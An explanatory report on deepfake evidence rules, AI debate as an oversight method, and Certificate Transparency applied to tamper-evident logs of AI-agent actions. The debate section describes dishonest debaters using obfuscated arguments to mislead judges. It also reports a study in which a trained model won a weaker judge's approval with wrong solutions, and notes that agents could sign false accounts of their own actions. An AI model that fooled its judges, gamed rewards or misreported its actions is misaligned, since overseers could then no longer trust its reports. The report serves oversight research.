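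Tesla's argument in the Huang case would probably have failed at the first step, because a general remark about deepfakes of Musk is not evidence about a particular recording. The second step accounts for the starting probability of forgery. In the example, a challenged recording that a forensic test flagged as forged would still be 89% likely to be genuine if one in 1,000 were a forgery, so it would pass. It would fail if one in 20 were a forgery.

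A separate proposal, Rule 707, would hold an AI system's conclusions to the reliability standards for expert testimony when a party offers them without an expert witness. It would not help with a disputed recording, because it applies only when the party offering the evidence acknowledges that AI generated it. The committee published the proposed rule for comment in August 2025. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the draft went back for revision in June 2026, along with the question of deepfakes.

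Neither rule is in force or seems close to it. The committee heard from experts on both rules in Boston on 15 October 2026. Specialists from OpenAI and Meta warned that it will become harder to tell whether recordings are authentic. But the committee appears split, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), possibly because only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had reported a deepfake challenge. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

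Critics object that stricter proof would mainly burden honest parties. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, told the committee that Rule 707 could impose higher standards on routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others warned that only wealthy parties could afford the necessary experts, and that opposing parties could use the rule to cause delay. The critics' case is stronger when forgeries are rare. If authenticating a recording cost $5,000 and one in 1,000 were a forgery, requiring proof for every recording would cost parties $5 million for each forgery they could catch.

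Honest parties may also lose privacy. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* notes that a person who has to rebut a deepfake claim may need to hand over raw sensor data, biometric records or a history of their movements. Companies and individuals may then record and keep more data about everyone in case they have to prove something later.

The objection has less force against Rule 901(c), because its first step spares a party from proving authenticity until the opponent has produced some evidence of forgery. How much this protects the party depends on what evidence judges accept as sufficient. If they accept a paid expert's opinion that a file "shows anomalies", a rich defendant can always force a poorer plaintiff to the second step. But some litigators argue that judges already accept AI evidence at face value, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive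 Votes*, so leaving the rules alone also carries a risk. Records with cryptographic proof of their integrity from the moment of creation would make either approach cheaper for honest parties.

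## Arguments too long to check in AI debate

A reviewer can have sound evidence and still be unable to judge the argument built on it, because the argument has too many steps. This is a central difficulty for AI debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate for AI systems whose work is too complex for people to evaluate directly. Developers would train the systems by rewarding the winner of each debate. The hope is that an honest debater can narrow a false claim down, round by round, to a single step that the judge can check.

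*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one AI system writing a large change to a program and another reviewing it. The reviewing system claims that one function gives a wrong result. The other defends the function line by line, until the dispute depends on whether the installed version of a software library matches its documentation. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

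Narrowing is very efficient if a debater knows where the error is. In an argument of 1,000 steps, the debater can point to the half that contains the error, then to half of that, and so on. Ten rounds are enough to reach a single step, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the judge checks only that step. The 2018 paper proved that a judge with modest computing power could in principle settle any problem in PSPACE, a class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but that may take an astronomically long time. The proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper included only one basic experiment, with images of handwritten digits, and left debates in ordinary language for later.

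### The human debates of 2020

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which people took the place of the AI systems. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive. The researchers then accepted only judges who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would be careful but still need the debate.

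Dishonest debaters were evasive and changed the meaning of their words halfway through. The researchers responded with stricter rules. For example, debaters had to state their claims explicitly, and an opponent could expose a change of meaning by questioning the debater's teammate, who had not seen the later part of the debate. But the new rules did not stop what Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments. In these, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument for it is long and neither knows which few steps are wrong.

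Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge has time to check ten. If nobody can say where to look, the judge has a 1% chance of finding the error, and would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, but that doesn't help because it doesn't show which step is wrong.

The honest debater can still say that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of the same length, and the judge can hardly tell the two situations apart. Ten randomly chosen steps will always be correct if the argument is sound, and will all be correct 99% of the time if it has one error. A judge who first thought an error was 50% likely should still think it 49.7% likely after checking ten steps and finding no error.

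Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. A fast test shows that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater could claim that it has none and split the claim into two parts, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. At least one part must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. A judge might learn to distrust this argument, since factoring is well known to be hard. In the physics debates, however, the researchers found nothing that reliably distinguished obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

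They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or robust enough to survive some mistakes. If an argument fails only when 100 of its 1,000 steps are wrong, ten random checks have about a 65% chance of finding at least one error. Many honest arguments are neither short nor robust. If all 1,000 steps are essential and their errors are independent, a judge must be about 99.99% certain of each step to be 90% certain of the whole argument, and a layperson can rarely be that sure of anything in physics.

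The post gives no figures for how often obfuscated arguments won, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. It shows that skilled people could often build such arguments, but not how common they would be in debates between AI systems.

### Deliberate doubt and hard questions

A dishonest debater who claims, without grounds, that a sound argument must contain an error is fabricating uncertainty. With an obfuscated argument, the uncertainty about where the error lies is real, but the debater created it by choosing how to divide up the question. The question may be easy, as it is for RSA-2048.

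Other questions are hard however a debater breaks them down. If nobody knows whether a new material will last fifty years, two honest debaters may both give long arguments with weak points they can't locate. Debate rules can't produce an answer that neither debater has, so the judge should ask for a probability and what would change it.

A judge who suspects obfuscation could ask the debater for a different argument for the same conclusion, though this is a weak test of honesty. A debater who knows the answer may have another argument, such as the fast test for prime factors. But experts often know things from experience that they can't turn into steps a layperson can follow, so an honest debater may have to give an argument that is very different from how it reached the answer.

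An AI system could also produce obfuscated arguments without any intention to deceive, because training rewards arguments that win. As with the clerk's payment screen, the remedy should work whatever the cause.

### The prover and the estimator

One remedy is to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more. But the debaters must produce the complete argument, which for the program in the earlier example would mean documenting why every piece of code works.

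Prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper, keeps the narrowing but gives the debaters different jobs. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into smaller claims. The estimator doesn't have to find an error. It only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
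2. The prover lists a few subclaims that together support its answer, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them, including how they depend on one another.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The prover divides that subclaim in turn, and they repeat the process until a claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

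In each round, the prover gains points if the estimator's new probabilities conflict with its previous estimate in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points if they conflict in the opposite direction. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the new probabilities. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also receives a small reward at the start if a random draw based on the estimator's first probability agrees with its answer.

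In a simplified, one-round version of the 1,000-step example, the estimator knows that one step is wrong but, like the prover, doesn't know which. It therefore rates every step 99.9% likely to be true. If the prover picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 points in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 points in the other, for an average of zero. Saying that 99.9% is too high also averages zero. The estimator can still rate the overall conclusion as false, since it knows that one step is wrong. In ordinary debate, the honest side loses if it can't locate the error, whereas here the prover has to show that the estimator's doubt is misplaced.

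### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee depends on a property called stability. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are related. When ρ is small, modest doubts about the subclaims cause only modest doubt about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. If 200 out of 300 studies favour the drug, about 50 of those 200, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 1,000 essential steps, ρ is 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each step could be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong.

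The theorem has two parts, where d is the number of rounds of division:

honest prover's expected reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

any prover's average reward ≤ (share of its answers that are correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

The first part applies to nearly all questions if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. It holds against any estimator, however powerful. In the second part, for every prover, some estimator can keep the reward this low with only moderately more computing power. This part doesn't require the argument to be stable, so it also covers obfuscated arguments. The designer can make the margin η as small as they like, but halving it roughly quadruples the estimator's work.

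With ρ = 4 and two rounds of division, an honest prover has an expected score of at least 1/64 of a point, or about 0.016. A prover that is right 80% of the time gets at most 0.0125 plus η. If η is below 0.003, the honest prover has the higher expected score, so training can reward honesty.

The protocol rejects arguments that are true but unstable, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. In effect it refuses by default, which protects the judge but makes the method less useful. The problem is worst for mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument. If a prover repeatedly halves a chain of 1,000 essential steps, ρ is 2 in each round and ten rounds multiply it to 1,024. Training would then need on the order of 1,000 debates for a useful signal, which is no better than picking steps at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check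 mathematical claims, leaving the protocol for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The number of subclaims per round, q, must also stay small because the estimator's work grows with 2^(3q). This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

A greater gap between the theorem and practice is that the theorem proves a good estimator exists but doesn't show that training will find one. The procedure used in the proof needs access to the true answers, so nobody could run it on questions whose answers are unknown. The guarantee also covers average rewards, not the verdict in any one debate, and assumes that the person in the last round judges correctly. In a different mathematical model, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) found that a judge who is not fully reliable can disproportionately reduce the accuracy of what the debaters learn.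 An earlier version of the estimator theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three of the authors found and corrected the error.

### Experiments with AI debaters

Early experiments mostly used reading comprehension. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, the judge could see only the parts of a short story that the debaters quoted. Training the debaters to win made the judge more accurate. But in such a setting a debater can often settle a question by quoting the right sentence, so part of the benefit may come from finding evidence rather than testing arguments. When judges could see all the material, the gains were smaller or absent.

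More recent studies often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI models judged claims about Covid and the climate. An adviser arguing for the truth helped them more than a debate did, but one arguing for the wrong answer misled them badly. Debate was safer, especially for the weaker judge, though its results could depend on which debater spoke first.

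In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human and AI judges on little-known scientific and technological topics. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The human experiments involved 507 people in all.

| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
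|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% | No |
| People, debate and weighted group vote | 46% | 65% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% | No |

Human judges improved, but individually they still ended only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 51% to 58%, was not statistically significant. Results for AI judges varied with the model and the set-up, and in most settings debate brought them no comparable gain.

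The mixed results for AI judges may partly depend on the critic, the debater that examines the other's answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and made no clear difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that obfuscation would be so damaging because a critic that can't locate the error gives the judge nothing specific to check.

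These experiments used debate to help a judge without training the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model judged the solutions without access to the correct answers. Without a critic, the trained model learned to win the judge's approval with wrong solutions, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held up much better as training continued. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

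This is the strongest evidence so far that debate can improve training, but it comes from runs with a word limit on critiques. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. They expect that, without a restriction of this kind, debate training will usually teach debaters to exploit the judge.

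### Long arguments remain untested

None of these experiments with AI debaters tested arguments that were long and hard to check. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words, so a whole debate had at most 600 words. That suits a human judge's limited attention, but it is too short for a 1,000-step argument. The DeepMind team put no word limit on the solutions, but the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems without help. Elasky and colleagues explicitly distinguish their method from the theoretical work on obfuscated arguments.

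Researchers sensibly start with questions that have known answers, because otherwise they can't tell whether the judge was right. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies AI oversight, adds that if debate training fails on such questions, it will almost certainly fail on vaguer ones. But success is less likely to carry over. The group expects that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate.

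Researchers can know the answer to a question even when the arguments about it are hard to check. For example, they could multiply two large primes, keep the primes secret, and have AI systems debate whether the product has any factors other than 1 and itself. The debaters would be unable to find the factors. Such a test should count both how often judges accept a long false argument and how often they reject a sound one of the same length. A judge who distrusts every long argument would never be fooled by one, but would learn nothing from the debate.

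## Certificate Transparency and records that cannot be quietly changed

In the debate about a computer program, the last dispute was over a fact the judge could look up. Looking it up settles the dispute only if nobody has altered the record. When the party that keeps a record has a stake in its contents, as Tesla did with its crash data, everyone else has to trust that party. An authenticated record removes the need for that trust. The best-tested large system of such records is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

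### The DigiNotar breach

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, usually a company, signs the file after checking who controls the name. Laurie points out in *Certificate Transparency* that browsers trust several hundred authorities, and any of them can sign a certificate for any site. A break-in at one authority therefore endangers sites that have never dealt with it.

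*Black Tulip*, the final report by the security company Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructs an intrusion at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. The intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July, and produced the first rogue certificate on 10 July. On 19 July staff repaired an automatic test that had stopped working, and it showed that the certificates issued did not match the company's records. DigiNotar cancelled the rogue certificates it could find and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the intrusion. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the company did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities.

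DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's sites. Someone used it to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. On 28 August, seven weeks after the first rogue certificate, a Gmail user posted on a Google support forum about a warning in Chrome. Chrome had an extra built-in check for Google's own certificates, a protection most other sites did not have.

Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but could not say whether there were more. The intruder had controlled all eight servers that issued certificates, and DigiNotar generally kept the logs on the same machines, where someone had tampered with them. Suspicious entries might still be useful evidence, but a lack of them did not prove that nothing had happened. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed its online status service to accept only certificates it knew to be valid, which is a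 form of refusal by default. Because nobody could separate the good certificates from the bad, browser makers stopped trusting the company altogether, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September. According to Laurie, the loss of trust stopped people in the Netherlands from buying and selling cars and clearing customs electronically.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who has kept a document's hash can therefore check years later whether a copy matches the original.

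A hash can't restore a lost document. If an outsider had held the hash of Tesla's collision snapshot, they could have used it to confirm that a recovered file was genuine, but not to learn what the car had detected.

A hash chain is one way to protect a series of entries. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so if someone changes entry 3, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 4. But a person who controls the whole chain can change entry 3 and then recompute everything after it. The chain therefore protects the entries only if somebody else has kept a later hash to compare.

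A digital signature shows who vouches for a record. The signer uses a private key, which stays secret, to compute the signature from the record, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the record has changed.

A valid signature proves that somebody used the private key, but that person may not have been its owner. DigiNotar kept its keys in a hardware security module, a device designed to stop anyone from copying them. But the intruder didn't need a copy to issue rogue certificates, because the module would sign them while a key was active.

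### The Merkle tree

Certificate Transparency arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree. In a log of eight entries, for example, H3 stands for the hash of entry 3 and H1–4 for the hash that covers entries 1 to 4.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | H1–8 |
| Third row | H1–4, H5–8 |
| Second row | H1–2, H3–4, H5–6, H7–8 |
| Bottom row | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |

The log's operator computes each hash above the bottom row by joining the two hashes beneath it and hashing the result. The root therefore depends on every entry, and the operator vouches for the whole log by signing the root.

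Suppose a reader has entry 3 and the signed root, and wants to know whether the entry is really in the log. The operator sends three hashes: H4, H1–2 and H5–8. The reader then takes four steps:

1. Hash entry 3 to get H3.
2. Join H3 and H4 and hash them to get H3–4.
3. Join H1–2 and H3–4 and hash them to get H1–4.
4. Join H1–4 and H5–8, hash them, and compare the result with the signed root.

If the two match, the entry is in the log. The three hashes are an inclusion proof. To fake one, the operator would have to find different data with the same hash. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, also requires the operator to put one marker in front of an entry before hashing it and a different marker in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

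Every time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. Twenty doublings turn one entry into 1,048,576, so the proof for a log of a million entries contains about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes, and the proof for a log of a billion contains about thirty.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, and a consistency proof shows that the current log still contains an earlier version unchanged. Suppose a reader saved the root, H1–4, when the log had four entries, and the log has since grown to eight. The operator sends H5–8, and the reader joins H1–4 and H5–8 and hashes them. The result should match the new root.

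If the old log had six entries, the operator sends H1–4, H5–6 and H7–8. The reader combines H1–4 with H5–6, which should give the old root, then combines H5–6 with H7–8 to get H5–8. Combining H1–4 with H5–8 should give the new root. If the operator has altered entry 2 in the meantime, H1–4 is different, and no set of hashes will produce both roots. For a million entries, a consistency proof contains at most 21 hashes.

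### How the logs work in practice

Before issuing a certificate, an authority normally submits it to several logs. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. Laurie explains that operators don't send an inclusion proof straight away because a log runs on computers in several places, which could take hours or even days to bring into agreement after a fault. The authorities would not accept such delays. Because an operator might break its promise, the plan described in ImperialViolet (2012), a blog by the Google engineer Adam Langley, was to require timestamps from several independent logs.

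Chrome has required timestamps for new certificates since 2018, and Safari and Firefox now do so too. These browsers will reject a rogue certificate that has no timestamps, and one that has them should soon appear in a public log. Monitors, programs that read every new entry, can then alert the site's owner. Owners can subscribe to such alerts, according to the project's website, Certificate Transparency.

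*Certificate Transparency*, the original specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, states that the logs help the people affected detect a bad certificate but do not stop an authority from issuing one. With such logs, Google could have seen the DigiNotar certificate for its own sites about a day after the intruder created it.

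### What the logs have exposed

In September 2015 a subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, issued a certificate for google.com without Google's knowledge. Google found it in the logs within three days. Symantec explained that it had been a test and admitted to 23 such certificates. Google's engineers then found more after searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 site names, plus 2,458 certificates for names that nobody had registered.

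Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer used the logs to find more certificates that Symantec should not have issued. Chrome and Firefox stopped trusting Symantec's older certificates during 2018. Outsiders had repeatedly corrected the company's account of its own conduct without needing to question its staff or inspect its servers.

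In 2016, Facebook's security team found two certificates in the logs that broke the company's internal rules. The company had them both cancelled within hours, before anyone used them.

Three days is much better than DigiNotar's seven weeks, but the comparison overstates how much the logs help, because Google and Facebook employ specialists to watch for such certificates and neither case involved an attacker trying to hide. A small company that doesn't subscribe to a monitor gets little direct benefit, although it gains something if authorities are more careful because others are watching.

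### When a log fails

Log operators have failed too. In late 2016 Google's Aviator log took longer than the permitted 24 hours to add some certificates. In 2020 the certificate authority DigiCert disclosed that attackers had broken into a server that held the signing key for one of its logs. In 2021 one wrong bit appeared in a stored hash in another DigiCert log, Yeti 2022, so the log's signed root no longer matched its entries. DigiCert couldn't correct the root without breaking the rule that a log never changes. All three logs stopped taking new certificates.

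Outsiders found the wrong bit by recomputing the hashes. Recomputing hashes could not have revealed the stolen key, because a signature made with a stolen key looks like any other. These failures did not affect most websites, because their certificates also carried timestamps from other logs.

A log's operator can also deceive people without breaking either kind of proof. An operator working with a dishonest authority could show browsers in one country a tree that contains a rogue certificate, and show the site's owner a tree that doesn't. Each tree is consistent with its own earlier versions, so each viewer's checks succeed.

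Laurie writes in his article that the log doesn't have to be trusted because anyone can check it. But the later specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling advises treating each log as a trusted third party until there is a defence against split views, in which a log shows different versions of itself to different users. Laurie's article proposed gossip as the remedy, with browsers and websites exchanging a few signed roots whenever they connected, but browser makers never adopted it widely.

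A newer remedy is the witness, an independent party that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Once the trees have diverged, an honest witness can sign roots from only one of them. Suppose there are n witnesses and a browser accepts a root only if k of them have signed it. Two conflicting roots need 2k signatures in total. Honest witnesses supply at most one each and dishonest ones at most two, so getting both roots accepted requires at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses.

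| Witnesses (n) | Signatures required (k) | Dishonest witnesses needed to split the view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Requiring more signatures makes deception harder, but then it takes fewer failures to halt the log. The calculation also assumes that the witnesses are independent, and five witnesses run by one company, or on the same vulnerable software, may fail together.

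### When nobody reads the log

Laurie warned that if logs became too large for anyone to watch, they "may as well not exist". Most logs therefore accept only certificates from authorities that browsers recognise, which keeps out junk.

Even so, an expert reader can miss an entry. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates covering 1.1.1.1, the internet address of a service run by the network company Cloudflare. Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued, although certificates had been in the public logs. Cloudflare runs its own monitoring service, but explained that the service did not raise alerts for numerical addresses. The company also had not switched on alerts for all its own sites because there were too many to review by hand, so in effect false alarms had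 led it to miss a real problem. Chrome, Firefox and Safari had never trusted Fina, which limited the danger, but Microsoft's software did.

Monitors can also miss certificates. In 2019 Bingyu Li, Jingqiang Lin and colleagues tested the main monitoring services and found that none could guarantee a complete list of the certificates for a given site. A site owner who relies on a monitor still has a smaller version of the original problem, because they have to trust someone else's account of what the log contains.

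### From certificates to AI agents

The IETF has generalised the design so that organisations can log any kind of signed statement, such as a test result or an approval. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe the scheme, known as SCITT, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. An issuer signs a statement, and a separate transparency service checks the signature, adds the statement to its log, and returns a signed receipt with an inclusion proof. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt later, even offline.

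The IETF published this architecture in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first formal stage for an internet standard. By late July, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 14 related drafts, at least eight of them about AI. Individuals wrote these drafts, and the IETF has not endorsed them. Several of the writers work at companies with a product in the area. With so many drafts, interest appears strong, but there seems to be no agreement yet on what a record of an agent's action should contain.

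Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, gives one of the more detailed proposals. The company that runs the agent would create a signed record of every "material action", such as moving money, making a contract, opening regulated data or changing an outside system in a way that is hard to undo. In the earlier example, the agent's request to pay a supplier €48,000 into a new account would qualify as soon as the agent carried it out. To reconstruct that payment, an investigator would need at least the following:

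| Part of the event | What to record | What an investigator could then check |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The user's request, standing rules, and files or messages the agent received | Whether anyone asked for this payment |
| Agent | Model, version, and the permissions it held | Whether it acted within its authority |
| Tool calls | Each call's input, output and time | When the account number changed, and where the new one came from |
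| Approval | Who approved, when, exactly what they approved, and what the screen showed | Whether the clerk could have noticed the new account |
| Result | The agent's report and the bank's own confirmation | Whether the money really moved |

Emirdag's record covers most of this, usually as hashes instead of full text. It has no specific field for what the reviewer saw, the information that would reveal withheld context. Storing hashes protects privacy and saves space, but someone must also keep the originals. If the company deletes the agent's instructions, the hash in the log shows only that instructions existed.

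*A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) describes a signed record of the decision made before an AI agent acts. A policy check allows, denies or challenges the action, and the record ties that decision to the exact bytes of the request. Nobody could then present an approval for a payment to one account as approval for a payment to another. The record would not show whether the person approving the request had read it, so it does not address approval fatigue.

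An agent's own account of the result is the weakest part of the record, because it is only a claim even when it is timestamped and signed. *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* separates proof that an agent is genuine from proof that it did what it claims to have done. For a payment, the bank can supply proof that the agent did what it claims, but an agent that reports having "checked the contract" may leave nothing for an outsider to confirm.

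### Missing entries

A browser enforces Certificate Transparency by refusing any certificate that isn't in the logs. If nobody refuses unlogged items, an issuer can leave things out of the log. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers may register some statements and not others, and advise people to reject any statement without a receipt. A company could apply the same rule to its agents. If the bank refused every payment instruction without a receipt, no unlogged payment could go through. The rule can't cover everything an agent does, because many actions, such as reading a file, involve no outside party who could refuse them.

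Emirdag also numbers the records. To verify one, an investigator checks that its content matches its hash, that it fits the hash chain, that the signature is valid, and that its number is one higher than the previous record's. A gap in the numbers shows that a record is missing. Numbering can't reveal an action that never received a number, or records removed from the end. If an agent took 100 actions and the company hands over the first 97 records, the series looks complete. For this reason, Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, proposes registering each record with an outside service. If the service has already received record 100, the company can't pretend that the log stopped at 97.

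Prompt registration also makes it harder to falsify an account after the fact. Under Emirdag's rules, a company must submit each record within 300 seconds of capturing it, which leaves little time to learn that an action went wrong and invent a better account. The records form a hash chain, which Emirdag says gives the same guarantee as a Merkle tree. A hash chain does expose changes, but linking an early record to the latest one in a chain of a million could take almost a million hashes, compared with twenty in a Merkle tree.

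### Who should hold the keys

The agent should not be able to use the signing key freely, because it could then sign a false account of its own actions. Emirdag gives the key to the company that runs the agent and recommends keeping it in a hardware module, apart from the software that captures the agent's actions. The module makes the key hard to steal, but the DigiNotar breach shows that an intruder who controls the right computer can still make the module sign false records.

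An independent custodian would run the log and sign the receipts with its own key. Emirdag considers the guarantees void if the company and the custodian are the same organisation. Even separate organisations can invent or suppress records if they conspire, which he calls the basic limitation of any two-party system. The custodian also needs customers, so a company that selects and pays its own custodian could choose an undemanding one. Registering the same records with two or three custodians would make a conspiracy harder, and witnesses could guard against split views.

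The clerk should sign each approval with a separate key that only the clerk holds. The company then can't invent an approval later, and the clerk can't deny having given one. The bank should also sign its own confirmation, so that an investigator could compare records from three parties with different interests. The comparison would still fail if all three relied on the same false input, such as a forged notice that the supplier had changed banks.

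### Agent logs can overload people too

An agent that takes one material action every ten seconds produces 8,640 records a day. At the clerk's pace of 72 seconds each, reading them would take about 173 hours. Programs would have to do most of the checking, and their task is harder than a certificate monitor's. A website's owner can say definitely whether they requested a certificate. Few of an agent's actions are that easy to judge, and the person who gave the instructions may not know which steps were necessary.

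Dividing the log among people who can recognise an error would help. A supplier can tell whether the company has its correct account number, and a department head knows whether the department ordered the goods. Each would need to see only a few entries. The rest could remain unread until something went wrong, as most organisations' records do. A log of this kind makes later investigation more reliable but does little to prevent the harm.

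No one has yet published evidence that signed agent logs work at anything like the scale of Certificate Transparency. The closest working systems record software rather than actions. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, iPhones send some AI requests to Apple's servers. Apple publishes hashes of the server software in an append-only log, and the phone won't send data to a server whose software isn't listed. The phone does the checking that the browser does in Certificate Transparency. Outside researchers can examine the listed software, but the log doesn't record what the AI did with any particular request.

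### Signed photographs and video

For media, the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A camera or editing program attaches a signed statement that contains the file's hash and details such as the device, the edits, and any use of AI. When someone edits the picture, the software can add a new statement that refers to the old one. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, add these statements to photographs automatically.

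In a dispute such as the one over Musk's recordings, anyone who called a signed file a forgery would have to explain how the forger got the camera to sign it. This is sometimes possible. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service, and later cancelled the certificates, after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign an image it hadn't captured. Even when the camera did capture the image, the signature can't show that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen.

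Missing C2PA statements are a greater practical problem. Most genuine recordings have none, so their absence is no evidence of forgery. Many websites also remove them. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a statement to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see this. C2PA has no equivalent of the browser that refuses an unlogged certificate, and probably couldn't have one, because a platform that rejected every unsigned video would also reject most videos from witnesses to crimes.

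### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its use. The Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, where they must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise.

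The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to the same dates as the rules on human oversight, 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

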